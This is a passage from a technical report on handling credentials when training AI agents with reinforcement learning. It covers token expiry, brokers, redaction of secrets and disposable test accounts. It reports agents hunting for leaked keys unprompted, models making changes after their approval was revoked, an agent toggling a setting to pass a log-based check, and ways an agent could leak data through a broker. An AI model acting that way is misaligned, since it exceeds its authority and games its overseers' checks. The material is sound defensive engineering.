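One remedy is to give each token a time to live that covers nearly every rollout, but a few rollouts run much longer than the rest. Even if a token lasts long enough for 99% of rollouts, about 8% of groups of eight will have at least one rollout that outlasts it. On DeepSeek's figures, that token would have to last over three hours, even though half the containers need less than 18 minutes. If the harness imposes its own time limit on rollouts, it can set the token to expire shortly after that limit. An agent that runs over then fails because of a limit that the designers chose and can state in the task.

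Renewal lets the harness use short-lived tokens in a rollout of any length by replacing each token shortly before it expires. If the harness replaces a 15-minute token every ten minutes, a token that leaks at a random moment works for ten more minutes on average. If the leak stays open, the thief also gets the next token. The new token also has to reach the agent's programs. A program that read the token when it started will keep sending the old one, and so will a model that copied the token into its commands. Renewal is simplest if the harness attaches the token to each request itself.

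The harness can also renew a credential after a request fails, if it resends only requests that the service certainly did not carry out. Chang and colleagues likewise retry a shell command only when the failure proves that it never started. A 401 error normally meets this condition, because the shop rejects the caller before processing the refund. Resending after a timeout is unsafe because the shop may already have paid the $40.

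If a credential still expires during a rollout, the trainer can discard that rollout's score. Chang and colleagues marked coding rollouts as aborted when a sandbox didn't start or a connection dropped, and removed them from their groups before computing the advantages. In the example, this would leave seven equal scores, so the model wouldn't learn a false lesson from the failure. Yan and colleagues similarly retry agent sessions that fail because of errors in the underlying system, and never score those errors as zero.

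Discarding rollouts whose token expired wastes the longest and most compute-intensive ones, and the model still gets no credit for long solutions that work. It also creates a small incentive to stall, because an agent gets a negative advantage for a wrong answer but none for waiting until its token expires. The harness should therefore check its own records to decide whether the token had expired rather than rely on the 401 alone, because an agent that mistypes its token gets the same code.

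### Paused rollouts and old snapshots

If a whole rollout can be paused and resumed, a time limit on agents doesn't bound how long a token must last. DeepSeek routinely interrupts training jobs to make better use of its GPUs. Huang and colleagues report that the training software then sends the platform a request to pause every sandbox in the interrupted job. For a container, the platform freezes all the processes and moves their memory to swap space. For a small virtual machine, it saves the memory and execution state in a snapshot and shuts the machine down. The next request to a paused sandbox resumes it automatically.

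The token's lifetime keeps counting down during the pause. If the harness issues a one-hour token at 14:00 and the pause lasts from 14:20 to 16:20, the token expires at 15:00, and the agent resumes with an expired token after only 20 minutes of use. Because waking is automatic, the harness may get no separate signal that time has passed, so it should compare the recorded expiry time with the current time before each call.

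The renewal code also has to keep running when the training job is interrupted. In DeepSeek's earlier design, the program that ran the agent was part of that job and stopped when the job did. To recover, the system reused the logged results of completed commands so that none took effect twice. This works for a refund, but a login has to be run again because its logged result is the old token. Since DeepSeek-V4.1, a separate container outside the interruptible machines has managed each rollout, and the training job reconnects to it after an interruption. That container is the natural place for the renewal code.

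A token can also leak from saved memory, which may contain a copy that nobody is using or watching. The harness can make that copy useless with one extra request, by revoking the token when it pauses the sandbox and issuing a new one when the sandbox wakes.

Snapshots cause a different problem when they serve as starting points. Chang and colleagues prepare each coding environment once, take a snapshot and restore it for every rollout, which is much faster than starting from scratch. If the preparation includes logging in to a service, every rollout starts with the same token. This removes the benefits of separate credentials, and the token may have expired before training begins. The harness should issue credentials only after the restore. If the snapshot includes the shop itself, restoring it also brings back the shop's table of valid tokens from that time, including any that the harness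 has since revoked. The shop then needs a new signing key or an empty token table after each restore.

### Cancelled rollouts

Trainers often cancel rollouts, for instance when a request takes too long, and Yan and colleagues list three ways a sandbox can survive cancellation. The caller may give up while the sandbox is still starting. The cluster may create the sandbox but report an error, so the caller assumes it doesn't exist. Or the request to delete the sandbox may fail, or the reply may get lost, and the caller assumes the deletion worked.

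Each has a counterpart for credentials. The second is the worst, because a service can issue a token whose identifier never reaches the harness, which then can't revoke it. Yan and colleagues' solution for sandboxes also works for tokens if the service lets callers label them. In their solution, every request to create a sandbox carries a unique identifier. After an error, the software looks up the sandbox by name and deletes it only if the identifier matches. The software also finishes creating a sandbox even if the caller has gone, so that something remains responsible for the result, and it repeats deletions until the cluster confirms them.

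The matching step prevents a serious mistake, which is deleting a sandbox that belongs to another owner. The equivalent for credentials is revoking the token of a rollout that is still running. Yan and colleagues tested an alternative that deleted the sandbox after any error, and when two requests used the same name, it deleted the other owner's sandbox in 40 of 40 trials. Their final version left no sandbox without an owner in 1,000 trials, which covered cancellations and errors at 25 different points. The trials ran against a stand-in for the cluster's control interface, and 25 more trials on a real cluster gave the same result.

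In a test that started 300 sandboxes and cancelled requests at random moments within ten seconds, Yan and colleagues' system left none behind, while OpenSandbox, an open-source alternative, left 191 running after 215 cancellations. The testers had given the OpenSandbox sandboxes a four-hour lifetime instead of the default ten minutes. If expiry works as configured, the 191 leftover sandboxes could run for up to 764 hours in total, compared with about 32 hours at the default.

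Even careful clean-up can fail. Yan and colleagues' software loses its list of pending deletions if the process that holds it stops. Kubernetes then removes the leftover sandboxes once the training job's own container is gone, but an outside service is not linked to the job in this way and will go on accepting the job's tokens. The software also does not search regularly for sandboxes without an owner, so it can miss failures that nobody has anticipated. Tokens with a time to live expire in both cases, however the clean-up failed.

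### What expiry cannot undo

Suppose the agent refunds the wrong order at 14:05. Revoking its token at 14:06 prevents the next refund and leaves the first in place.

Santos-Grueiro's *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* starts from this asymmetry. An agent reads an approval, prepares a request and sends it later, and somebody may withdraw the approval in between. The last point at which the service can still refuse is the moment it commits the change, that is, makes it permanent. Santos-Grueiro argues that the service should check authority in the same indivisible step. The approval must still be live and cover this exact change, the facts it assumed must still hold, any steps it depends on must be complete, and nobody may have cancelled the branch of work that sent the request. One approval has to pass every test:

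∃ approval J such that, for every test k, J passes k.

The same approval must be live and name the current version. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, approval 4 covers that version, and the ticket's owner then revokes approval 4. If the check tests the two conditions separately, it passes because approval 3 is live and approval 4 names version 8, and it allows a change that no live approval covers.

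Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks in which an approval, or a fact behind it, changed partway through. The instructions said to make the change only while the approval and its conditions held. The table counts the runs that completed the task without valid authority. (Claude Fable 5's provider refused some requests, so its totals are smaller.)

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
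|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

The first column is weak evidence of how careful the models were, because an agent without a signal could not see most of the changes. The last column is more informative, and shows that a status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but made much less difference to models that rarely used it.

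When separate services held the approval and the ticket, rereading both just before the write caught approvals that had already lapsed but missed every one revoked after the reread. Santos-Grueiro's remedy for this case is a single-use grant for the exact change, with an expiry time. The grant can outlive the approval behind it, but a very short life blocks legitimate work. With sixteen workers sharing one client process, requests took a median of 342 milliseconds to arrive, and almost none succeeded within a 100-millisecond limit. With a process for each worker, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds and over 95% succeeded, as long as the workers were changing different tickets.

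In three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of agents, Santos-Grueiro revoked the agent's authority just before its first change to the database. Four of the five models made the change in all their runs, and the official scorer gave full marks each time because it checks only the database. Training with such a scorer would reward agents for acting on authority they had lost. If the service enforces revocation at the moment of the change, the change fails and the agent doesn't get the reward.

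The evidence is limited because the 18 tasks are synthetic and each ran once per condition. A service that checks at commit blocks unauthorised changes by construction, so its perfect record in the experiments is expected. The check also can't catch a mistake that the agent's permission allows, such as refunding customer 812's toaster instead of the kettle.

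## Keeping the real secret out of the agent's reach

Scope and expiry limit what a leaked token can do, but in the designs so far the agent still holds the token and can copy it anywhere. A credential broker instead keeps the real credential outside the sandbox and adds it to the agent's requests, so the agent can refund order 4417 without holding the key that authorises the refund.

### What code in a sandbox can read

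Developers usually give a program its key in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to the program when it starts. The harness sets `SHOP_API_KEY`, and the shop's client library reads the key from it. Everything else the agent runs can read it too, including the command `env`, which prints all such variables, and any package the agent installs. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, a documentation page for developers who connect their own environments to its agents, warns that a secret from a well-protected store is still exposed once someone injects it into the environment.

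Hiding the key elsewhere in the sandbox doesn't help much. Daytona, which rents out sandboxes for agents, used to pass a customer's API credential to a process that held it in memory. Its standard image let any user become administrator without a password, so anyone with a shell in the sandbox could read the credential and impersonate the customer. According to Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026), the company fixed this on 9 April, the day a researcher reported it.

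Agents also look for keys without being told to. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, planted nine credentials in a simulated code repository and gave it to an agent built for security testing. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) reports that the agent found eight of the nine in every run in which it investigated. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt asked only for a review of the repository's security. The model then declined to use the credentials. A security-testing agent is more likely than most to search for secrets, but this one used only `git` and `grep`, which any coding agent has.

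An agent can also leak a key by accident. If it reads a configuration file to learn a variable's name, the key enters its context, and the agent may then copy it into a test file or a commit. Docker, which sells a sandbox product, says AI-assisted code leaks secrets at about twice the baseline rate.

Two researchers at Stony Brook University published 300 container images, which are packaged copies of software, with decoy keys inside. According to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026), the median time to first use of the Amazon keys in the first 100 images was 51 seconds. A token that leaks during a 40-minute rollout has 20 minutes left on average, which is long by comparison. Narrow scope helped, because no bot spent money with the OpenAI and Anthropic keys that had restricted permissions.

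### A refund through a broker

Docker's *Architecture* and Docker's *Manage credentials* describe one broker in detail. It belongs to Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in small virtual machines, and it works as a proxy, a program that receives network requests and passes them on. In the refund task, a full version would work like this:

1. The agent writes the refund request with a placeholder, such as `proxy-managed`, where the key should go.
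2. The request leaves the sandbox by the only available route, which leads to the proxy.
3. The proxy checks that the destination is the shop. A stricter broker also checks that the request is a refund, for order 4417 and for at most $40.
4. The proxy fetches the shop's key from a store that the sandbox cannot reach.
5. It replaces the placeholder with the key and forwards the request.
6. The shop pays the refund and replies. The broker removes any copy of the key from the reply and passes the rest to the agent.

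Docker's walk-through doesn't include the check on amounts or the cleaning of ordinary replies, but the proxy by default hides the token that an OAuth login returns. In a test that DZone published, a search of the sandbox's environment variables found no key, although the agent made authenticated requests throughout the session.

Cleaning the reply matters because a service may send back what it receives. Docker has an experimental option that replaces a placeholder anywhere in a request, including the body. Suppose the shop lets the agent attach a note to an order. The agent writes the placeholder in the note, the broker swaps in the real key, the shop saves it, and the agent reads the key when it retrieves the order. This follows from the documented behaviour and is not a reported attack. Replacing the placeholder only in the header that carries the login prevents the leak. Searching replies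 for the key also works, unless the shop returns it in another encoding or in pieces.

A broker should also refuse requests that it can't complete. According to 21st.dev's *Security & limits*, its proxy drops any request that still contains a recognisable placeholder after rewriting. If the broker forwarded such a request, the shop would return a 401, and the checker would record the broker's failure as the agent's.

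Most APIs use encrypted connections, so the proxy has to decrypt each request before it can change a header. The sandbox must therefore trust a certificate that the proxy controls, and programs that accept only the shop's own certificate will stop working. Docker's proxy adds credentials only to web requests and forwards other traffic unchanged. The SQL version of the refund task would need either a broker that supports the database's login procedure or a password inside the sandbox that works only on one disposable copy of the shop.

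A broker also makes it easier to renew tokens during a rollout, but its default settings can cause problems. When Docker's proxy gets a key from an outside store, it reuses that key for 55 minutes by default, so a 15-minute token would expire long before the proxy fetched another. Docker also makes a stored key available to every sandbox unless the user limits it to one. In training, that default would bring back the problems of a shared credential, even though no agent could read the key.

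### A signed statement in place of a stored key

If the broker stores a permanent key, a thief who breaks into it can keep using the key long afterward. Workload identity avoids this by having the platform sign a short-lived statement that identifies the running sandbox and the service the statement is for. That service then exchanges the statement for a temporary credential.

E2B, another company that rents out sandboxes, documents such a system. When the developer creates a sandbox, they name the services that will need to identify it, up to five. Each name gives the agent's code a placeholder, and E2B's proxy replaces the placeholder with a newly signed token every time it forwards a matching request. The token contains:

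- the issuer, which is E2B;
- the subject, which identifies the project and this one run of the sandbox;
- the audience, which is the one service that should accept the token;
- the times between which it is valid.

The receiving service checks the token's signature and each field. The audience field names the service the token is meant for, and Amazon Web Services rejects a token meant for another service. Without this check, a dishonest service that received the token could present it to Amazon and pose as the sandbox.

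If the token's audience is Amazon, the developer first creates an Amazon role and specifies that sandboxes from their E2B project may use it. Amazon then exchanges a valid token for temporary credentials, so nobody has to store a permanent Amazon key. The exchange should happen outside the sandbox, because Amazon's reply contains the temporary credentials in readable form. These credentials remain valid after the token expires, and E2B warns that they keep working after the sandbox has ended. Amazon's shortest role session is 15 minutes, so after a five-minute rollout the credentials still work for another ten minutes unless the harness revokes them.

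E2B's recommended condition admits every sandbox in a project, so all rollouts get the same permissions unless a session policy for each rollout narrows them. The feature is in private beta. The documentation from E2B, OpenAI and Docker describes how their products are meant to work and gives no evidence of how these designs hold up over thousands of training rollouts.

### Keys for the agent's own software

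The agent's software may need a key even if the task does not. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a system for training coding agents, runs the harness inside the sandbox, and the harness calls the model from there. If the model's API requires a key, a simple set-up leaves that key within the agent's reach.

OpenAI accepts that code in the sandbox can read one key, so it limits what that key can do. This environment key can connect an environment to OpenAI's service but can't authorise any other API action. The application key, which can start sessions and pay for model calls, stays outside the sandbox. If an agent prints the environment key, a thief might be able to use it to connect their own machine, but couldn't run up a bill for model calls.

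Anthropic has a stricter rule for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. It introduced the rule after models reached real computer systems during such tests. Under *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, cybersecurity evaluations should by default have no internet access except a connection to the model's own API, and the API keys should stay outside the environment. Testers should check this setup before every evaluation. Evaluations resemble training because in both, agents attempt the same tasks thousands of times, and Anthropic plans to extend the guidance beyond evaluations. It has published no figures on how well the rule works.

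### Secrets in the transcript

Unlike most software, a training system records any secret that it prints on the screen. In Du and colleagues' system, every call to the model passes through a recorder that saves the exact tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Finished rollouts then go to the trainer, and researchers can inspect them in a live display. If an agent runs `env` and the output includes the shop's key, the key reaches the recording, the trainer's data and perhaps a researcher's screen. Anyone who later reuses successful rollouts as examples for another model copies the key again.

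Language models can memorise such strings. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini, Liu and colleagues put random numbers into the text used to train language models, and then checked how highly each model ranked the true number among all the numbers it could have been:

exposure = log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(rank of the true one).

A secret nine-digit number has its maximum exposure, about 30 bits, when a model ranks it ahead of every other nine-digit number. Researchers also recovered secrets, including a credit card number, from models trained on real emails.

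Those models learned to predict all the text they saw, whereas reinforcement learning usually trains on only part of it. Du and colleagues train the model only on tokens it wrote, and treat tool output as context. The model is therefore not trained directly on a key that appears in the output of `env`. But if the agent copies the key into its next command, the model is trained on the copy, and a high score makes the copied tokens more likely.

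Training on one rollout in which the model copies a key probably does little to make it memorise that key. An update raises the score of a token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gave it. A model copying a visible key may give each token a probability of 0.999, so the factor is 0.001. At a probability of 0.1 the factor would be 0.9, or 900 times as large. The update therefore mostly reinforces copying whatever key is visible. The risk of memorising grows if thousands of rollouts share one key, or if someone later trains another model to imitate whole transcripts, including tool output. It would take experiments, not just this arithmetic, to find out how often reinforcement learning makes an agent memorise a key.

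Redaction replaces the secret with a harmless marker. Because the harness issued the keys, it can search for the exact strings, which is more reliable than a general-purpose scanner that relies on patterns typical of keys. The harness still misses a key that the agent has encoded or printed one character at a time.

The harness should redact tool output before the model reads it. Du and colleagues' trainer recomputes each token's probability, which requires the exact context the model saw. If someone edits the transcript after the rollout, the trainer computes probabilities for a conversation that never took place. If a key gets through anyway, the trainer can give the rollout a weight of zero, as Du and colleagues do for rollouts that fail from infrastructure errors. They keep those rollouts in the batch, so the key would still have to be removed from the stored copy.

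A broker prevents most of this, because the transcript contains only the placeholder. Network logs need separate attention, because any log made after the broker rewrites the request contains the real key. Revoking the token when the rollout ends makes every remaining copy useless.

### Using a key without holding it

An agent behind a broker can still do whatever the broker allows. Docker mainly checks where a request is going, so an agent allowed to contact a shop can make deletions there as well as refunds, unless the key's scope forbids them. Docker also lets code in the sandbox request signatures from an SSH key, which proves identity to remote machines and can sign commits. The code can't copy the key, but it can use the key to sign a commit that the developer never saw.

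An agent can also leak data through an approved destination. Docker's built-in list for GitHub includes the site where users publish snippets of text. If the network rules and the token both allow it, an agent could post a customer table there, and the broker would authenticate the request as designed.

On a shared machine, the broker also has to identify which sandbox sent each request. If an agent can run commands in another sandbox, as an unrelated container once could in Yan and colleagues' system, it can send requests that the broker will sign with that sandbox's key.

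Every request passes through the broker, so it can count requests, which a scope usually can't do. For example, it can allow one successful refund per rollout and refuse the next. If the shop supports idempotency keys, which are labels that identify a repeated request, the broker can attach the same key to each retry, so that a refund the agent resends after a timeout pays out only once.

### When the broker fails

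On 30 November 2026 Docker patched a flaw involving kits, which are add-on packages that set up an agent and declare which services it needs. Endor Labs, the security company whose researcher found the flaw, reports in *CVE-2026-136998* that a kit the developer had approved once could send a real Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub key to an attacker. According to Docker's documentation, the software is meant to ask again if a kit requests a domain that the developer has not approved.

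SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the affected versions of the software recorded the approved domains but did not check them on later runs. An attacker could publish a kit update that named a new destination, and Docker's proxy would add the developer's key and send it there without asking. The security logs did not show that the proxy had added a key, so the traffic looked normal. The flaw affected 13 services. PCQuest adds that the researcher, Peyton Kennedy, demonstrated it with a test Anthropic credential, and that the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

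The agent's virtual machine worked correctly, and the placeholder kept the real key out of it. The mistake was letting a package that outsiders could update control where the key was sent. The same mistake is possible in training systems that use environments from outside suppliers. An environment can declare which services it needs, but the list of destinations that may receive a credential should be stored where the supplier can't edit it. The broker should check that list on every request and log each use of a key with the rollout number.

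The store behind the broker can also leak. Docker normally keeps keys in the operating system's protected store. On Linux servers without one, including many training machines, it uses a file that any process with read permission can open. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists a flaw from November 2026 in which a malicious sandbox could cause the user's copy command to bring in a file from the host, in the worst case the one with the keys.

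A central store also makes a single break-in more valuable, as happened at OpenCode, which makes a widely used open-source coding agent. Its Console service stores a team's OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys and uses them to make requests, so team members never see the keys. According to Infosecurity Magazine, on the night of 16 October 2026 intruders got into an old system that OpenCode was shutting down, and may have exposed saved keys. The incident affected 1.4% of Console users. UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users*, relaying a TechCrunch report, mentions unauthorised charges of hundreds of dollars, and in several cases more than $1,000. Anthropic and Google blocked keys they considered compromised. As of 20 October, OpenCode had not disclosed how the attackers got in, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized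 charges* (2026).

The bookkeeping for leaks can be extended to cover this. If each of N rollouts holds its own key and leaks it with probability q, the expected number of leaked keys is N × q. If a broker holds K live keys at a time and has a probability Q of a break-in during the run, the expected number is Q × K. The broker comes out ahead only if

Q < N × q / K.

If each of 209,000 rollouts had a one in 100,000 chance of leaking its key (an invented figure), about two keys would leak without a broker. A break-in at a broker holding one live key for each of the 3,072 rollouts in a training step would expose all 3,072. The broker would therefore lose more keys on average than it saves if the chance of a break-in during the run were above about one in 1,470. This assumes that all the keys are equally harmful and that the thief gets only those live at the time. OpenCode's users had saved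 keys that worked until someone cancelled them. A broker that stores only short-lived keys limits the loss, but if it can also issue new ones, an intruder can keep issuing them until someone shuts the broker down.

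## Disposable accounts on real services

A broker keeps the shop's key away from the agent, but every refund it allows at a real shop still spends real money. Training on a test tenant, where all the people and data are invented, avoids most of that loss. The tenant can be an account with the provider or a separate installation of the same software. The agent still encounters the real login, permission checks and error messages, but the $40 refund goes to an invented customer.

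Some providers offer a built-in test mode. Stripe, which processes card payments, issues separate test keys, and a refund made with one goes through the usual steps without moving money. Only the key determines whether a request runs in test mode or live mode, so an agent that finds a live key can still pay out real money.

### The life of a test account

*AliyunConsoleAgent* (Rong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning on real Alibaba Cloud accounts. The agent follows Alibaba Cloud's written instructions in the web console to find steps that no longer work. Each rollout has exclusive use of a test account borrowed from a pool.

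Most tasks can't be done in an empty account. An agent can't cancel a virtual machine that doesn't exist, for example. So for each of more than 4,000 documents, the system stores a description of the resources that must exist, their exact settings, and code to create, check and destroy them. On virtual-machine tasks, loading this starting data raised the success rate from 33.81% to 84.39%. Missing data therefore caused most of the earlier failures, but a trainer would have counted them against the agent.

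Once the data is in place, the harness issues the credential. Most published environments log the agent in automatically. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) sets up fictional users whose accounts already contain data and starts each task in a logged-in browser. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), the browser attaches the login to every request, and the prompt includes a note that the agent doesn't need to log in. This keeps passwords out of the transcript, but the agent gets no practice at logging in.

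After the rollout, the checker reads the result from the service's API or logs. If a task has a clear success event, Rong and colleagues look for it in the account's audit log. They include entries from shortly after the rollout ends, because some changes take effect late. For other tasks, two language models judge the rollout, and the trainer discards it if they disagree.

When a task is scored from a log, the agent is rewarded for the actions recorded there, and the final state of the account may not matter. One task told the agent to turn off auto-renewal, which was already off. Before reinforcement learning, the model did nothing and failed. Afterwards it turned auto-renewal on, turned it off again and passed. Rong and colleagues count this as progress, which is reasonable for an agent whose job is to test documented steps. It would be strange in a customer's account, where an agent interrupted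 halfway would leave a paid renewal on.

The last step is to reset or delete the account. Resetting is harder on a hosted service than in a sandbox, because the designers can't take a snapshot of somebody else's servers. Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found that fully resetting a developer account on Salesforce, a customer-records service, amounts to creating a new one. For their 300-task benchmark, *SCUBA*, they instead save the account's configuration files beforehand and restore the ones the agent changed. This works because they know which settings each task should change, but an agent in training will sometimes change others. A safer method is to compare the whole account with a blank one and withdraw the account from the pool if anything differs.

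A reset also has to replace the account's credentials. If a token from the last rollout still works, it gives access to the next agent's account. Rong and colleagues rotate credentials automatically. The reset should also remove any keys, users or app permissions that the agent created.

### Separate, pooled or shared accounts

| | New tenant for each rollout | Pool of tenants, reset after use | One tenant for many rollouts |
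|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Highest, and providers may cap the number | A fixed set of accounts and reliable reset code | Lowest |
| Delay before a rollout | Creation and loading | Loading only, if a clean tenant is free | Little or none |
| Rate limits (caps on requests per hour) | Usually one allowance per rollout | Usually one allowance per rollout | All rollouts share one |
| Interference | Least | Leftovers from earlier rollouts | Leftovers, and other agents at work |

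Creating a new tenant every time is the cleanest design, but providers seldom expect customers to open thousands of accounts. Amazon Web Services keeps a closed account for 90 days before permanently deleting it, and limits how many accounts an organisation can close in a month.

Rong and colleagues considered running tasks one after another in a single shared account. Going through one product's documentation took about five days that way, compared with roughly an hour with enough separate accounts and machines. Running the tasks at the same time in a shared account would be quicker, but agents would then change each other's resources, causing failures that look just like wrong decisions. An agent can also leave finished work or answers in a shared account, where a later agent can find them.

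Sharing an account is much safer when the tasks only read data. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025) fills one Salesforce account with synthetic business records, and according to Dai and colleagues its tasks never change them. *CRMWeaver* (2025) used these tasks for reinforcement learning, with sixteen rollouts per group. For stability, it ran database queries on a local copy, but its text-search tool still called Salesforce's live API. Such a set-up should use a read-only credential, because an agent may try to write data even when its task doesn't require it.

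*WorkArena++* (2024) runs its tasks on ServiceNow, which companies use to manage IT requests and other office work. The benchmark creates a new user at the start of each task and deletes that user at the end, so an agent that rearranges its columns doesn't affect the next one. Business records are less isolated, because many users can see the same tables. In one task, the agent has to delete duplicate expenses, but only among those whose description contains a particular label, which appears to separate that task's records from those of other tasks. An agent that forgets to filter by the label could delete other tasks' records, unless the user's permissions prevent that.

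In some tasks, giving each rollout its own user isolates it even less. The original *WorkArena* (2024) includes tasks in which the agent logs in as another user, as a support technician might. An agent with a credential that permits this can potentially act as anyone on the instance, including the users of other rollouts, so tasks like these need an instance to themselves.

Designers can also let sessions share software while keeping each session's data separate. *WEFT* (2026) does this for tool services that it runs itself. Serving 50 sessions from one process used 95.7% less memory than giving each session its own process. With 100 tasks and everything starting cold, the median wait for the first tool call fell from 10.5 to 4.8 seconds. A customer of a hosted service can do this only if the provider offers it.

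### How many accounts a pool needs

Each rollout occupies a tenant for the rollout time T plus the reset time R. A pool of P tenants can therefore start P/(T + R) rollouts a minute, while keeping C rollouts going at once requires C/T. Setting the two equal gives

P = C × (T + R) / T.

Suppose the refund task takes 40 minutes, a reset takes 10, and the trainer keeps 3,072 rollouts going, the number that Chang and colleagues run per training step. The pool then needs 3,072 × 50/40 = 3,840 tenants. If the task takes only five minutes, the answer is 9,216, because each tenant now spends two-thirds of its time being reset. (Both durations are invented, as are the failure figures below.)

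Failed resets can matter more than slow ones. If 2% of resets fail and each failure takes a tenant out of use for a day, the average reset time rises from 10 minutes to 38.8 minutes, and the pool for the 40-minute task grows to about 6,050. A trainer that starts all its rollouts together and then stops to update the model can reset its tenants during the update, and needs only 3,072 of them if every reset finishes in that time.

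Yan and colleagues faced a similar problem with code sandboxes. Their optional pool prepared 724 sandboxes in advance and created another 167 on demand. Accounts can't be created on demand if a human has to register or approve them.

Published training on real accounts has run at a much smaller scale than the example. Rong and colleagues report about 300 tasks an hour with more than 200 sandboxes, or roughly 40 minutes per task. If resetting an account took another 10 minutes, they would need about 250 accounts to maintain that rate. At that rate, a training step of 3,072 rollouts would take more than ten hours, and the 209,000 rollouts of the Amazon run would take 29 days.

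Rate limits may also determine the number of accounts. GitHub normally allows a user 5,000 API requests an hour. Tasks in Wu, Liu and colleagues' *MCPMark* (2025), a benchmark that uses the official GitHub and Notion APIs, take 17.4 tool calls on average. If 3,072 rollouts ran at once and each took 40 minutes, they would make about 80,000 calls an hour. That would need at least 17 GitHub users, even if each call made only one request. Setting up, scoring and resetting tasks takes more requests, and GitHub has stricter limits on requests that create content. A rollout that fails because it hit a rate limit should not count as a wrong answer, for the same reason as one whose token expired.

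### Whether the provider allows it

A free developer account doesn't necessarily allow its owner to train on it. *WorkArena++* reserves random seeds 0 to 9 for evaluation and permits tuning on tasks generated from other seeds, although it recommends tuning on a different benchmark. But ServiceNow also hosts instances for the WorkArena benchmark, and its terms for those forbid training and storing personal data. Applicants must tick a box agreeing to use them only for evaluation. A team that wants to train on the same tasks therefore needs instances with different terms.

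A service's terms can also limit the number of accounts in a pool. GitHub's terms of service allow a person or company one free account, plus one for automated work, and forbid automated registration. The 17 users in the example would need paid accounts. Test modes have limits too. Stripe allows fewer requests per second in its test environment than in live use. It also discourages load testing there, and thousands of simultaneous rollouts would closely resemble a load test.

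Rong and colleagues trained on the service of their own employer, Alibaba Cloud. Their experience shows that real accounts can support this kind of training, but an outside customer may not get the same quotas or permission. *CUA-Gym* (2026) calls real websites unsuitable for reinforcement learning because they have logins and rate limits and their state is difficult to restore, so it uses imitations of them.

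Installing real software on one's own machines avoids many of these obstacles. For *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wanted an inbox with hundreds of emails from different people. On Gmail, this would have required hundreds of Google accounts for every user of the benchmark, so they ran the mail server Poste.io in a container. They also replaced Shopify with WooCommerce, an open-source online shop. Scripts clear the old data and load the new. With ten parallel processes, one model completed all 108 tasks in about 70 minutes, or 6.5 minutes of process time per task. The benchmark still uses remote services, such as Google Sheets and Notion, where its designers can manage the starting state.

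The drawback is that the agent learns WooCommerce and may later have to work in Shopify. Wu and colleagues found that models did worse on remote services than on local ones, and suspect that training data for remote services is scarce. The best model passed 76% of tasks on a local PostgreSQL database, 48% on GitHub and 42% on Notion. But it passed only 43% of browser tasks on local pages, so the difference may be due as much to the tasks as to where the service runs.

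| Environment | Use | Accounts | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and colleagues | Training and evaluation | One pooled cloud account per rollout | Scripts destroy the task's resources |
| *CRMWeaver* | Training | Live Salesforce API and a local database | Tasks only read |
| *CRMArena-Pro* | Benchmark | Salesforce account with synthetic records | Tasks only read |
| Dai and colleagues | Benchmark | Salesforce developer account | Restores changed settings |
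| *WorkArena++* | Benchmark, with some seeds open to tuning | New ServiceNow user per task | Deletes the user |
| Wu and colleagues | Benchmark | Remote GitHub and Notion, other services local | Restores the starting state |
| Li and colleagues | Benchmark | Mix of remote and self-hosted services | Scripts clear and refill the data |

Several of the benchmarks could serve for training, but a benchmark can tolerate a slow reset or an occasional manual repair more easily than training can. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) rates WorkArena as realistic but not sandboxed, because its remote instances lack snapshots and a reset that always produces the same state. Fixing the version of the agent's tools doesn't solve this, because a live service's answers can still change. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), another benchmark, runs 36 tool servers in fixed-version containers but tests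 them against live services.

### Ways out of a test tenant

Actions in an account can still have real effects when its data is invented. A firewall around the sandbox controls what the agent's own code sends, but it doesn't stop a hosted shop from sending emails and charging cards from the provider's servers.

**Email and webhooks.** A refund usually triggers an email to the customer, and the address a designer made up for customer 812 may belong to someone. Addresses that end in `.invalid` are safe because that ending is reserved and never assigned. Salesforce adds it to users' addresses when it copies a company's live system into a test one, but not to the addresses in customer records, so the customers in those records can still receive mail. It is more reliable to turn off delivery in the tenant, or to send all mail to a server inside the environment, where the checker can also read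 it.

A webhook is a message that a service sends to another program when something happens, such as a refund. If the designer copied the test shop from the live one, its webhooks may still point to the real warehouse or accounting system. Stripe's test mode also delivers webhooks to whatever address the account has registered. Set-up should delete every webhook and add back only those that point to a receiver inside the environment.

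An agent that shares a document or adds a collaborator may email a stranger and, if the stranger accepts, give them access to the tenant. When a task needs colleagues, its designers can create accounts in the tenant for invented ones beforehand, then configure the tenant to block invitations to anyone else.

*Toward Autonomous UI Exploration* (2025) limits what the agent can do in the browser. Its agents explore a self-hosted copy of the code-hosting software GitLab, and any attempt to visit an outside site or upload a file leads to a page telling the agent to treat the action as successful. In two of its three modes, agents also can't log out. These measures keep the browser on the GitLab site, but they don't block emails or webhooks sent by the GitLab server. In a training task, the message could also teach the wrong lesson if the checker gives credit for an upload that never happened.

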